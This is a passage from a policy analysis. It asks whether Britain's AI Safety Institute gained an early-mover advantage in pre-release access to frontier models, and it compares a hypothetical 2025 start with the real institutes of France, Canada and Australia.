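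The American developers write their documentation in English and draw on much the same pool of English-speaking researchers as AISI. A language barrier may have slowed cooperation with Japan or France, but language can't explain why Britain's influence differs from that of Australia, Canada or Singapore, where English is also a working language.

Ten cases are too few for any statistical method to separate the effects of starting early, having a large budget, having a home developer and having legal power. Even if each factor is treated as a yes-or-no question, there are 16 possible combinations, and adding intelligence ties makes 32. Several of the ten also influenced one another, so they aren't independent.

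Differences in secrecy may further distort the comparison. AISI publishes a lot, and American developers often mention it when they release a model. An institute in Seoul or Ottawa with similar access but less publicity would look much less successful. If several of the institutes listed as "none confirmed" turned out to have access, Britain would look less unusual, and the case for an early-mover advantage in access would be even weaker.

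### What if Britain had started in 2025?

What would a country with Britain's money, allies, language and intelligence service lack if it set up its first testing team in January 2025, with no previous taskforce and no earlier promise from developers?

A Britain that started later would have missed some early tests, but perhaps not the most important ones. The real Britain took 14 months from announcing its taskforce in April 2023 to its first developer-confirmed test in June 2024. At the same pace, the late starter would have reached its first confirmed test in March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos. It would have missed Gemini Ultra, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but could have tested Mythos and both GPT-6 models.

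That estimate could be wrong in either direction. A newcomer in 2025 could learn from published research and from developers who already knew how government testing worked. But those developers would already have the American centre as a partner and might see little reason to add another. When Sunak asked for access to models in 2023, governments had barely begun to test them, and three companies agreed within weeks of his setting up a taskforce.

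The late starter would also have few of its own results from older models to compare with new ones. It could get some of these results later by testing older models that are still on sale or whose weights are public, but it couldn't recover what testers learn from watching a developer change a model between an early version and the public one.

The newcomer's biggest loss would probably be influence over shared methods. Other institutes would already have chosen their tools, most likely American ones, and it would have had good reason to adopt them too. With more money it might have built better software, but it could not easily have persuaded a dozen teams to retrain.

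The late starter would have lost less influence over the summits. It could still have hosted one in 2023, since South Korea hosted one six months later without an institute. The programme might have covered government testing less, because the host would have had no taskforce to show and no early promises to extend. France and India would have been just as free to change the focus of later summits. In September 2026, Washington could have made the same request about the late starter's testers as it made about AISI.

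No real country closely matches this description. France started in the month described and has a capable cybersecurity agency, but it works in another language, under EU law, with a mandate that covers far more than frontier models. Canada started two months before France and shares Britain's intelligence ties, but has a small fraction of Britain's budget. Australia resembles Canada in both respects and started about a year after it.

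Australia could still become a useful test. If its budget rose to British levels and developers were giving it named models before release a year or so later, Britain's head start would look unimportant. If developers still preferred AISI despite the larger Australian budget, that would be the best evidence so far for the early-mover claim. But Australia also plans to legally require developers to accept independent evaluation, so better access might come from the law rather than the larger budget.
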